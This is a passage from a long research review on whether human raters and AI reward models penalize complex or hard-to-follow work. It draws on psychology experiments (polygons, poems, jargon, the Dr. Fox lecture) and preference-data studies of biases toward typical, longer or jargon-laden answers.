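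Outside music, the results are more varied. Van Geert and Wagemans list studies in which liking rose steadily with complexity, as it did for snowflakes, and others in which people liked solid objects least at medium complexity. They attribute some of the disagreement to researchers defining complexity differently. In one study they discuss, appreciation of pictures rose with the number and variety of elements but peaked at medium asymmetry. Another study found that a person's liking for one type of complexity did not predict their liking for other types.

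### The limits of what people can take in

If people dislike complex things because they can no longer follow them, liking should depend on how much they can process. Working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, has room for around seven separate items by older estimates and closer to four by newer ones. Similarly, listeners who have to say which of several pitches they just heard do well with about four possible pitches, but make more and more mistakes as the number grows.

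What counts as one item depends on what a person knows. A mathematician can remember the opening of the Miller–Rabin program as a single step, while a newcomer has to keep track of the subtraction, the repeated halving and the number of halvings. Raters can also reread an answer and take notes, so a long answer made up of separate points may strain them less than a short one in which every line depends on the others.

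In 1964, Harry Munsinger and William Kessen proposed that people prefer the amount of uncertainty that matches their ability to process it, and that much less is boring and much more is confusing. Callister describes their main experiments. In one, people judged sequences that ranged from repetitive letters through ordinary prose to random letters, and they preferred those in between. In a later version, children also preferred sequences in between, but younger children preferred ones closer to the repetitive end. This fits the theory, since younger children can process less.

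Results for random polygons fit the inverted-U theory less well. Munsinger and Kessen used figures with between 3 and 40 corners, and liking formed a W, with high points at both ends and in the middle. They suggested that people saw meanings in the simplest and most complex figures. They then ran two more experiments, one with only 5 to 25 corners and one that corrected for meaning, and found an inverted U in both. The first left out the extreme figures that had contradicted the theory. The second is better evidence, although the researchers thought of the correction only after the original prediction had failed.

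The theory also predicts that experience moves the peak, because experienced people can process more. Art students' liking for the polygons kept rising up to 40 corners. Vitz found that people with training and interest in music preferred more complex tone sequences, and that people who had seen many random line drawings came to like the complex ones more. But he found no significant differences with a second type of line drawing. Dorfman and McKenna found an inverted U among art students as well as psychology students, and another researcher found no connection between interest in art and preference for complexity. Munsinger and Kessen (1966), in *Stimulus variability and cognitive change*, report that experience with shapes of varying complexity changed which ones people preferred, based on four studies with 863 children and adults.

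Reber and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts may like complex art more than novices do. First, training makes such art easier to take in. Second, experts pay more attention to the ideas behind a work and to standards of good taste, so they may mark down a simple work even though they enjoy looking at it. Expert raters of AI outputs could make the same mistake and reject a simple, working program because it looks amateurish.

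Repeated exposure does not always increase liking either. In one experiment that Reber and colleagues cite, liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, it had increased if the repetition was inconspicuous but decreased if it was obvious. Even when exposure increases liking, it may not make people better judges. For example, a rater who has seen a hundred Miller–Rabin programs may feel comfortable with the next one but still miss a bug in it.

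### Do people stop liking what they can no longer follow?

Few studies measure both how much people like something and how well they can process it. Callister reports that Munsinger and Kessen found a direct relation between the complexity people could recall and the complexity they preferred, which supports their theory.

Munsinger and Kessen's other measures fit the theory less well. *Structure, variability, and development* (1966) reports seven studies in which 1,559 children and adults estimated the complexity of figures and sorted them into categories. Estimates became steadily less accurate as complexity increased, with no sudden drop that could mark the point where people lost track. Sorting was least accurate at medium complexity. If people liked the figures they could sort best, liking would have been lowest at medium complexity, where the theory predicts it should be highest.

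In Benson and colleagues' more recent drum experiment, listeners also heard 52 pairs of rhythms and said whether the two in each pair were the same. People who did better on this test got more pleasure from the medium and complex drum patterns, but not from the simple ones. One explanation is that people enjoy complex rhythms more when they can follow them. Benson and colleagues point out another possibility, that people who enjoy such rhythms may have tried harder on the test.

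There is some evidence that people who can process more also like more complexity. But none of these experiments found the point at which each person could no longer follow what they were rating, then checked whether their liking fell there. The inverted U could arise because people lose track, or just as easily because they follow everything and find it too busy.

### From pictures and melodies to answers

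A polygon can't be right or wrong, so a person's rating of it only reflects taste. Someone who dislikes a figure with 40 corners hasn't overlooked its quality, because it has no quality apart from how much people like it. The inverted U for polygons must therefore have a different cause from the one in the default-rating model, where people miss hidden value, so it is not evidence for that model.

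The rising half of the curve may not apply to AI outputs. People probably give low ratings to a triangle or a repeated letter because it is dull, but someone who needs to know whether a number is prime is unlikely to mind that a working program is dull. If boredom matters less when people want something useful, liking might just fall as complexity rises, or depend mostly on how useful the answer seems.

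Liking also depends on viewing time. Güçlütürk and colleagues showed each image for one second; the effect of contrast on liking for circles had disappeared by ten seconds. A rater who spends several minutes on an answer has more chance to get past her first reaction, though a tired or hurried rater may not.

The finding most likely to carry over is that people use ease of processing as a source of information. Reber and colleagues note that people rely on it to judge truth as well as beauty. A rater who struggles to follow the Miller–Rabin program may therefore take her own effort as a sign that the program is wrong. If so, the experiment with background music suggests that telling her the test rests on difficult mathematics might help, because she could then attribute her discomfort to the mathematics rather than to the program. But this is a guess based on people's reactions to pictures,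 and she still wouldn't know whether the program works.

Text is closer to what raters judge, and readers' preference for simpler poems suggests that people like ease in text too. But a poem has no correct answer either. To test whether people reject good work because they cannot follow it, researchers need work whose quality they can establish without relying on its raters.

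## Experiments on people judging work they cannot fully follow

People often have to rate work they only partly understand, such as a poem full of allusions or a research proposal from another field. Experiments have found that people sometimes mark such work down and are sometimes impressed by it. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers made the wording or presentation difficult rather than the idea.

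### Readers who prefer the simpler poem

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) compared five poems each by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T.S. Eliot, with five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of each poet. The study used ChatGPT's first attempts. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, half by one poet and half by ChatGPT, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

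In a second experiment, 696 other people rated five poems by humans and five by AI on overall quality and 13 other qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and every AI poem outscored every human one. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems did not score reliably higher.

Porter and Machery suggest that people preferred the AI poems because these were easier to understand. Most participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. The AI poem in the style of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness, while Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn and mentions a 17th-century French moralist. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems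 and 29 times about AI poems.

But Porter and Machery did not vary how simple the poems were, and the two sets differed in other ways. In the full collection, 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. The AI poems beat the human ones by the widest margin on rhythm, so readers may just have liked regular verse. The complaints about sense came from the first experiment, whose participants did not rate the poems' quality.

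Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts that readers found the AI poems easier, but points out that most of the chosen poets were not writing for a mass audience. He suggests that poets such as Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better. If accessible human poems like theirs lost by just as much, difficulty would probably not explain why readers preferred the AI poems.

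Even if difficulty is the reason, the result doesn't show whether readers marked the human poems down or gave them a default rating. To tell these reactions apart, the experiment would have needed simple poems that the readers thought were bad. Davis considers the AI poems banal and the real Whitman poem incomparably better than its imitation, but the readers probably thought the AI poems were good.

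### Trained and untrained readers

People who know more about writing often make the opposite choice. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three AI models got the same instructions. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing who wrote them. In a second round, the AI was a version of ChatGPT with extra training on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

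The table gives the odds ratios for writing quality. A value of 1 means no preference, and higher values favour the AI.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The general readers favoured the AI even when the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers. The researchers did not measure how well anyone followed the passages, so this doesn't show that the general readers found the human ones too complex. The trained readers seem to have reacted partly to faults in the AI's writing. They were less likely to choose passages that a detection program flagged as AI-written, and clichés and similar features of style explained about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalize such passages, perhaps because they missed the faults or noticed them and didn't mind.

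General readers also hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on writing quality in the first round was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Averaging the ratings would remove this noise, but not the gap between the two groups.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the qualities behind such disagreements. They combined five datasets, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how predictable the text was. They trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences and checked which features it relied on. The readers fell into two groups. Readability and richness of language mattered most to one group, mostly non-experts, while the development of themes and emotions mattered more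 to the other, mostly experts.

This fits the idea that non-experts care more about ease, but it isn't strong evidence that they dislike difficulty. Marco and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much it helps to predict a reader's choices, not by whether the reader wants more or less of it. Sentence length, for example, could get the same score for a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them. The experts and non-experts also came mostly from different datasets and read different stories, so the stories may explain some of the difference between the groups.

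### Long words and faint print

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) tested whether difficulty itself lowers ratings by keeping the content fixed and changing how hard it was to read. He ran five experiments with students at Stanford University. In the first, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate-school application essays with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students then decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. In the other four, they rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

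| What differed | Students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long synonyms in an application essay (admission score) | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Two translations of Descartes, author not named | 39 in both Descartes groups | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| The same translations, Descartes named | as above | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Shorter words in a sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| A hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
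| Faint, streaky print | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The third experiment addresses an objection to the first, that readers might have been reacting to the clumsiness that swapping words by a fixed rule can cause. Oppenheimer used a similar rule to replace long words in the sociology abstract with shorter ones, and ratings went up.

All four experiments point the same way, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. Going by the test results Oppenheimer reports, chance alone would produce differences at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time in the first experiment, 6% in the second, 5% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Psychologists usually want a figure below 5%. The four results together are more convincing than any one of them, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

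The last experiment reversed the pattern. Oppenheimer gave some students an essay printed with low toner and others a clean copy, and those with the low-toner copy judged the author more intelligent. He argues that they could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author and overcorrected. The experiment had only 27 students, so it needs replication. If the result holds up, a rater who is told that the Miller–Rabin test rests on difficult mathematics might also overcorrect and approve Miller–Rabin programs too readily, including broken ones.

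Oppenheimer does not conclude that complexity always lowers ratings. The students in his experiments could probably work out what the long words meant, and the words added nothing. He thinks a long word may help when it is the most precise one available, and that experts might react badly to a text without their field's jargon.

### Reviewers of unfamiliar research

Scientists who review grant proposals often judge work outside their own specialty. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real funding competition for research on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact without knowing who had written them.

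A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. Scores rose slightly with novelty, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. This looks like the inverted U from the experiments on taste, but here people were judging quality. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told Times Higher Education that people have cognitive limits (*Highly novel research proposals 'being systematically rejected'*).

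The most novel proposals may have deserved their lower scores. No one knows how good the proposals really were, and Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that very novel research has worse prospects. Novelty, measured here by new keyword pairs, is also different from difficulty, since a new combination of ideas can be easy to understand. The result also depends on statistical adjustments. After adjusting for the proposal's topic, format and author's record, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Without any of those adjustments, the difference was 0.25 points and could easily have been chance. The adjusted estimate is based on at most 72 proposals, because the researchers had the necessary information only for applicants from the host university.

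The result for expertise is firmer, because the researchers assigned proposals at random, and it is in the opposite direction. Reviewers who had never published on these diseases scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On a finer measure based on keywords, the reviewers furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than the closest ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems, while a proposal's merits are easier for everyone to see.

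Outsiders weren't harsher than specialists, which suggests that they didn't mark down whatever they couldn't follow. They probably didn't give it a default rating either, because that would have bunched their scores more closely together, and their scores varied about as much as specialists' did. The simplest explanation is that outsiders judged each proposal on the parts they understood and missed some of the faults. Similarly, a rater who can read code but knows no number theory might like a Miller–Rabin program's clean structure and overlook the bug.

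There is also no good evidence that reviewers penalized novel proposals because they failed to understand them. If they had, specialists should have penalized novel proposals in their own area less than outsiders did. The researchers found no significant sign of this, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

### Lectures, jargon and nonsense

The classic demonstration of people marking up work they cannot follow is a lecture from the early 1970s, described in Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly suspected that an impressive enough lecturer could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something from meaningless content. They hired a professional actor, introduced him as "Dr. Fox", an expert on mathematics and human behaviour, and had him give a lecture full of contradictions and invented words. The audiences, mostly mental-health professionals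 and educators, rated it favourably. But no one gave a sensible lecture for comparison, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much of the approval was due to his title, his charm or his obscurity.

According to a summary in the magazine Discover, a follow-up had 207 students watch lectures that separately varied how lively the delivery was and how much material they covered. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. They gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but content made no difference to their ratings when it was lively. The lively lectures also led to better test scores, so students had some reason to prefer them.

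Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the original experiment and added a question about learning. Students in every sample again enjoyed the empty lecture, but they did not believe that they had learned from it. A researcher who looked only at their overall ratings would have wrongly concluded that they were fooled about the content. *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists this as the only replication and classes the result as mixed.

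Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, tested the effect of obscure writing. Among ten management journals, the more prestigious ones were harder to read, with a correlation of 0.7. That could be because good research is harder to explain, so he also rewrote passages from such journals to be easier or harder to read, without changing their content, and showed them to 32 faculty members. They rated the research as more competent when the passage was harder to read.

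Scientific language can also make a weak argument more appealing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant mentions of brain scans or brain regions. Laypeople and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad, but neuroscience experts did not. All three groups still preferred good explanations overall, so the jargon hid only part of the difference.

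Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect with students in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. A related claim, that pictures of brains make articles more convincing, has less support. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with almost 2,000 people in total in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* and found little or no effect.

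Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, asked people to rate the profundity of meaningless sentences that a computer had assembled from impressive words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating in the first study was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who did better on tests of reflective thinking gave lower ratings.

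The rating of 2.6 is slightly below the middle of the scale, although this result is often cited as proof that nonsense impresses people. In a later study in the same paper, people rated the nonsense as less profound than real motivational quotations and more profound than mundane statements. This is roughly what we would expect if people gave the nonsense a default rating. A rating near the middle is still a false positive, because a meaningless sentence deserves the lowest mark.

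### What decides the direction

Oppenheimer and Armstrong made almost the same change to their texts and got opposite results, possibly because their readers had different beliefs about what difficulty means. Oppenheimer argues that readers' reactions depend on these beliefs, and suggests that his results would reverse if readers expected intelligent authors to be hard to read. Professors who have spent years reading dense journals may well expect that. The kind of text can't be the whole explanation, because Oppenheimer's students also preferred the simplified version of an academic abstract. The explanation based on readers' beliefs is untested, because no one gave Armstrong's passages to students or Oppenheimer's to professors.

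The authority of the source matters less than the Dr. Fox lecture might suggest. Naming Descartes raised the author's rated intelligence by 1.8 points for the easier translation and 1.6 points for the harder one, so readers penalized difficulty about as much as they did without his name. Porter and Machery found that people rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that a human had written them. In both cases, a respected source raised ratings without making readers prefer the harder text. In RLHF, the two answers usually come without names or from similar AI systems, so the source's reputation doesn't favour either one. Signs of authority within an answer, such as citations and technical terms, can still affect which answer raters prefer, and reward models may learn to favour jargon too.

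Expertise helps people see faults such as clichés, irrelevant mentions of brain regions or flaws in a research plan, but it doesn't consistently make them kinder to complex work. The effect of lacking expertise is harder to predict, since non-experts were harsh on difficult poems while scientists from other fields were generous to unfamiliar proposals. Perhaps people are harsh when they can't get the gist of something, and generous when they get the gist but can't check the details. The scientists knew what a research proposal should look like and could see what each one hoped to achieve, whereas some readers of Eliot couldn't tell what the poem was about.

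This is a guess, and the Dr. Fox lecture is a counterexample, since it had no gist. If the guess is right, a rater may be generous to a Miller–Rabin program, because she can easily see what it is for, but harsh on a page of unexplained number theory from the same AI system.

Ratings also depend on the question asked. Peer and Babad's students gave the same lecture good marks for enjoyment and poor marks for learning. None of the other experiments described here asked people whether the work was correct. They asked about quality, intelligence, impact, competence, satisfaction or profundity, all of which people can rate from a general impression. Raters asked about correctness might notice that they don't know whether the work is correct, but they would be no better able to check it.

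These results apply only so far, because hard wording is different from hard ideas. Oppenheimer's students lost nothing by preferring the plainer essay, since it made the same point, and training on that preference would teach an AI system to write clearly. But a rater who rejects Miller–Rabin gives up a much faster program, and rewording the slower one won't make it as fast. To measure that kind of mistake, researchers would have to know which answer was better and vary the difficulty of the idea while keeping the wording equally clear, and none of these experiments did both.

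## What preference data and reward models show

Preference data consist of the choices used to train AI systems, so they are more direct evidence than ratings of polygons or poems. But usually nobody has checked which answer in a pair was really better. Researchers can still ask whether raters penalize complex answers when other things are roughly equal, and whether reward models learn to do the same. Most of the evidence concerns features related to complexity, such as unfamiliar wording, length and jargon, rather than complexity itself.

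### What developers ask of raters

A rater who marks down a complex answer may be following instructions. For the HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang and colleagues asked raters to score each of two answers on five scales before choosing between them. One scale measured the complexity of the language, from 1 for an answer a young child could understand to 5 for one that requires deep expertise. When choosing, raters had to prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, length and finally complexity, so complexity would usually have no direct effect on the choice.

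There were exceptions in both directions. Raters had to penalize an answer that stuck to childish concepts when the user had asked for a PhD-level one. They also had to mark down an answer for clarity if an average adult would find it very hard to understand and a much more accessible one was possible. If two answers tied on everything else, raters could choose the one whose level of complexity they preferred.

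Under these rules, a rater who understands both prime-number programs could reasonably choose the simple one as clearer or the Miller–Rabin program as more helpful. A rater who doesn't understand Miller–Rabin can't tell whether a simpler program would have worked as well, so she can't limit the penalty to needless difficulty, as the developers intended. She may take off marks for clarity, as the rules seem to require, even though no simpler program is as fast.

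The raters skipped requests that required fluency in another language, and raters outside the programming group also skipped those that involved non-trivial code. But they could not skip a hard question about number theory. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often they use it and not penalizing them for it. A developer could use those records to see which answers raters fail to understand, which a forced choice hides.

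The raters' written reasons suggest that complexity seldom decided their choice. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the short justifications contained words associated with each quality. About half had words related to correctness, half to clarity, and 31% to length. Only 9.2% had words the team associated with complexity, such as "simple", "easy", "difficult" or "depth". The share was 10.7% for science and 12.5% for programming. But the count doesn't distinguish praise for a simple answer from complaints about a simplistic one. The team also counted "confusing" and "unclear" as clarity words, and a rater who couldn't follow a response would probably use words like these.

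Raters agreed about as much on science and programming as on general requests, scoring about 0.9 in all three areas on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If many raters had been guessing about technical answers, they should have agreed less on those. This is weak evidence, though, because the team had already discarded the ratings that disagreed most with the others, and raters who share a dislike of complex answers would agree anyway. The answers also came from models that were popular in August 2024, some of them very small, so specialists could probably follow most of what they read.

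### A preference for familiar text

Raters seem to favour typical text. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was using a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. The measure was the average log probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to test whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

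An answer's odds of winning rose by 42% to 47% for each standard deviation by which it was more typical than its rival. With the Llama figures, an answer one standard deviation more typical would win about 59% of the time. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5), and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either figure. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

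Training would amplify this preference. Odds of 1.42 to 1 correspond to a lead of 0.35 points in reward. Suppose the starting model writes typical answers half the time and equally good but less typical answers the other half, and the two kinds are one standard deviation apart in typicality. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a typical answer by e^(0.35/β), so the share of typical answers rises from 50% to 67% with β at 0.5 and to 97% with β at 0.1.

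The exponent from *Verbalized Sampling*, γ = 1 + α/β, makes the effect look much stronger. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7, and odds of three to one between two equally good answers would become about 1,600 to one. But the exponent applies to the probability of a whole answer, while the estimate of α comes from averages per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the matching exponent is

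1 + α/(100β) = 1.057,

and the odds only rise to 3.2 to one, since odds of three to one between answers of that length amount to a tiny difference per token. The measured bias is enough to shift a policy toward typical kinds of answer, but not enough to justify the larger figure.

Typicality is also different from complexity. Textbooks and code repositories contain many near-identical Miller–Rabin programs, so a base model may assign high probability to each line of one even if the rater can't follow it. A story about a goldfish who audits a lighthouse is improbable, but a child could follow it. Complex answers may be less typical on average, though the 6,874 pairs don't show whether they are. If they are, a preference for typical text would count against them.

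The design would also miss the most important mistake here, which is rating a correct answer as less correct because it is hard to follow. The researchers matched answers on raters' correctness scores, not on actual correctness. If a rater can't follow a working Miller–Rabin program and gives it 2 out of 5 for correctness, the analysis compares it with other answers she scored 2, so it doesn't detect her penalty.

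The result also cannot show an inverted U, because the formula has a single slope for typicality. It can show that raters like typical text more or less, but not that they like a middling amount best. If ratings rose with typicality and then fell for the most predictable text, the fitted slope would combine the rise and the fall. There is some reason to suspect this pattern. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell when the text was either very probable or very improbable. They also point out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so raters who mark it down may be right.

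Length is another possible confounder. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that when a base model reads a text without the prompt, short texts look unpredictable simply because they provide little context. The one-word reply "Silence", for example, scored as extremely surprising. They avoided this by placing the prompt before each text, and they adjusted for length when they studied preferences. The main analysis in *Verbalized Sampling* accounts for the prompt but not for length, so some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for longer answers.

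*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a rougher test on four datasets, using five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. The test did not adjust for correctness, and good answers may be more predictable than bad ones. The pattern also appeared in the one dataset labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, so human psychology can't be the whole explanation.

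If AI writing becomes more predictable because raters prefer typical text, the shift should appear when developers train a model on preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories after each stage of training. They used a base model from the other family to measure how predictable each story was.

| Stage of training | OLMo-2: change in surprise per token | Zephyr: change in surprise per token |
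|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After training on preferences | −7.0% | −24.0% |

The stories became more predictable mainly when the models learned to imitate examples, and preference training made them no more predictable by this measure. A second measure, based on how closely the stories matched what each family's own trained model tends to write, kept rising during preference training. So preferences may make a model's writing more typical of its family without making it more predictable in general. The study used small models and only ten prompts, but it suggests that typicality bias in preference data is not the only cause of predictable AI writing, and perhaps not the main one.

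The same models also judged which of two stories was better. No trained version favored the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did, though the data don't rule out a shift of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the models more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

### Longer answers

In some preference data, raters don't favour longer answers, contrary to the usual view. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) collected Chinese preference data from people and from the AI model GPT-4o. The table gives the average answer length in characters.

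| Who chose, and from what | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, published test questions | 438 | 454 |
| People, real users' requests (for testing) | 437 | 446 |
| People, real users' requests (for training) | 440 | 433 |
| GPT-4o, real users' requests (for training) | 458 | 394 |

The answers people preferred were about as long as the ones they rejected, while the answers GPT-4o preferred were 16% longer than the ones it rejected. People may not care about length, or they may like somewhat longer answers and dislike much longer ones, so that the two effects cancel out in the average. Plotting the share of wins against the difference in length would help distinguish these explanations.

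Wen and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of length from GPT-4o's choices by discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. A reward model trained on the balanced data matched people's choices on real users' requests 76.8% of the time, up from 74.3%. GPT-4o's preference for longer answers was therefore partly an error, at least as a guide to what people want. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may avoid a human bias against complexity but introduce a stronger bias toward length.

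*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which GPT-4o made answers longer while changing nothing else. People preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. Longer answers in ordinary data can also contain more information, so people who like information and dislike padding could prefer longer answers there and shorter ones in the experiment.

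### Jargon, vagueness and lists

The same experiment gives the best evidence on whether reward models learn to penalize difficult language. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 short questions that people had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with more jargon, and rewrote that version in plain language. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. In one example, the plain version said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version said that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

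Three online workers from the United States or Britain compared each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs. The researchers tested other features the same way, except that three of them judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions were about research on language technology. The table shows the share of pairs in which people or reward models favoured the version with more of the feature. The last column is for reward models after extra training against length, jargon and vagueness together.

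| Feature | People | Reward models | Reward models after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Just over 23% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 45.2% |
| Vagueness | Well below the reward models | About 61% | 38.5% |
| List formatting | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% | Not part of this training |

People rejected jargon in about four pairs out of five, so they do penalize difficult language when it adds nothing. The reward models showed almost no preference either way. Training a policy with them would do little to discourage jargon, and would somewhat encourage long responses and broad, unspecific claims.

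The reward models disagreed with the majority human preference on more than half of the pairs. If they had favoured jargon at random 47.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on about 49%. Their scores therefore carried almost no information about when people find jargon acceptable.

The reward models' training labels help explain this. All four models were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets with both human and AI labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Perhaps jargon in ordinary data tends to come with expert knowledge or with questions that call for it, whereas the experiment removed those advantages. A reward model trained on ordinary data can't easily separate raters' preference for jargon from their preference for what comes with it.

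This experiment doesn't show how raters treat an answer that is both harder and better, because the workers, like Oppenheimer's students with the plainer essay, lost nothing by rejecting the jargon. It also doesn't show whether the workers marked the jargon down or gave it a default rating, because the researchers did not compare it with a plain answer that was obviously wrong.

A vague answer may be easy to read yet hard to fault, because it makes few claims specific enough to be false. In one example, two answers addressed how researchers had studied clarification questions. One explained particular methods, while the other listed broad themes such as "data utilization" and "diverse applications". The expert judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward models scored the vague one higher. If raters mark down what they can't follow, a policy could learn to write vaguely, which would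 make its answers look simpler without making them more useful.

The result for lists is more encouraging. People and reward models both strongly favoured the more structured version, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. A list can make the same material easier to take in, so this preference rewards a model for presenting complex content clearly instead of removing it. When the material suits a list, that is the better way to avoid a penalty on complexity.

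### Do reward models penalize complexity itself?

A larger analysis suggests that reward models do the reverse. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied two datasets in which people talked to chatbots and judged the replies. In PRISM, about 1,400 people scored replies from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. From the other dataset, which the researchers call Community, they used a part in which about 770 people picked the best of four replies from a single model.

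The researchers trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of each dataset, leaving out each person's choices five times. This let them compare how well the reward models predicted a choice when they had trained on it and when it was new. The researchers then used another model to estimate which features of the replies explained this performance. Nine of the features measured length, complexity or variety of words, such as the number of sentences, syllables per word and named entities.

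The reward models tended to score longer and more complex replies higher, so on new pairs they predicted people's choices better when people preferred the longer, more complex reply than when they preferred the shorter, simpler one. The models could get the exceptions right only by memorizing them in training. In PRISM, the replies they had to memorize were often very brief, sometimes a single word.

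Verhoeven and colleagues describe the effect as "fairly linear", meaning that it grew with the difference in complexity. The exception was variety of vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total. The reward models did better when the preferred reply had less variety. The researchers suspect this is because a few rejected replies consisted of long strings of random words. Length is another possible explanation, because longer texts repeat more words and so tend to score lower on this measure.

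A roughly straight line is evidence against an inverted U within the range of these conversations. If reward peaked at medium complexity, extra complexity should have raised the reward for simple replies and lowered it for complicated ones. But people in these datasets mostly chose their own topics, so they could probably follow most of the replies. The trend may not continue when replies are too complex for the reader, and the same caveat applies to the music studies in which liking only rose.

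The measures of complexity are superficial too. A rambling reply about holiday plans can have long sentences, long words and many names, while a compact Miller–Rabin program has few of these but is harder to follow. The results are also only correlational. In PRISM, the best predictor of the reward models' performance was which chatbot had written the reply. If people liked certain chatbots for other reasons, and those chatbots also wrote long replies, this could look like a preference for complexity. The main reward models had only a billion parameters, though the pattern held in a check with three billion.

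Together with the jargon results, this makes it seem unlikely that reward models of this kind learn to penalize complexity in ordinary chat. They seem more prone to overrate length and sophisticated wording. Neither study tested answers that were demonstrably better but too hard for the raters to follow, so a penalty could still exist for those answers.

Ratings of AI-generated images could also help answer the question, since much of the psychology of complexity is about pictures. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) examines a related problem, whether automatic scores for images favour prototypical ones. For comparison, six people looked at 900 pairs of images and said which better matched a written description, with the option of a tie. But a prototypical image can be complex, such as a typical portrait of a golden retriever that shows every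 hair, and an odd one can be simple, such as a blue triangle with a moustache. The six people were also judging accuracy, not how much they liked the images. A test for complexity would need pairs of images that match the description equally well but differ in how much detail they contain, rated by both people and a reward model.

### Correcting the ratings

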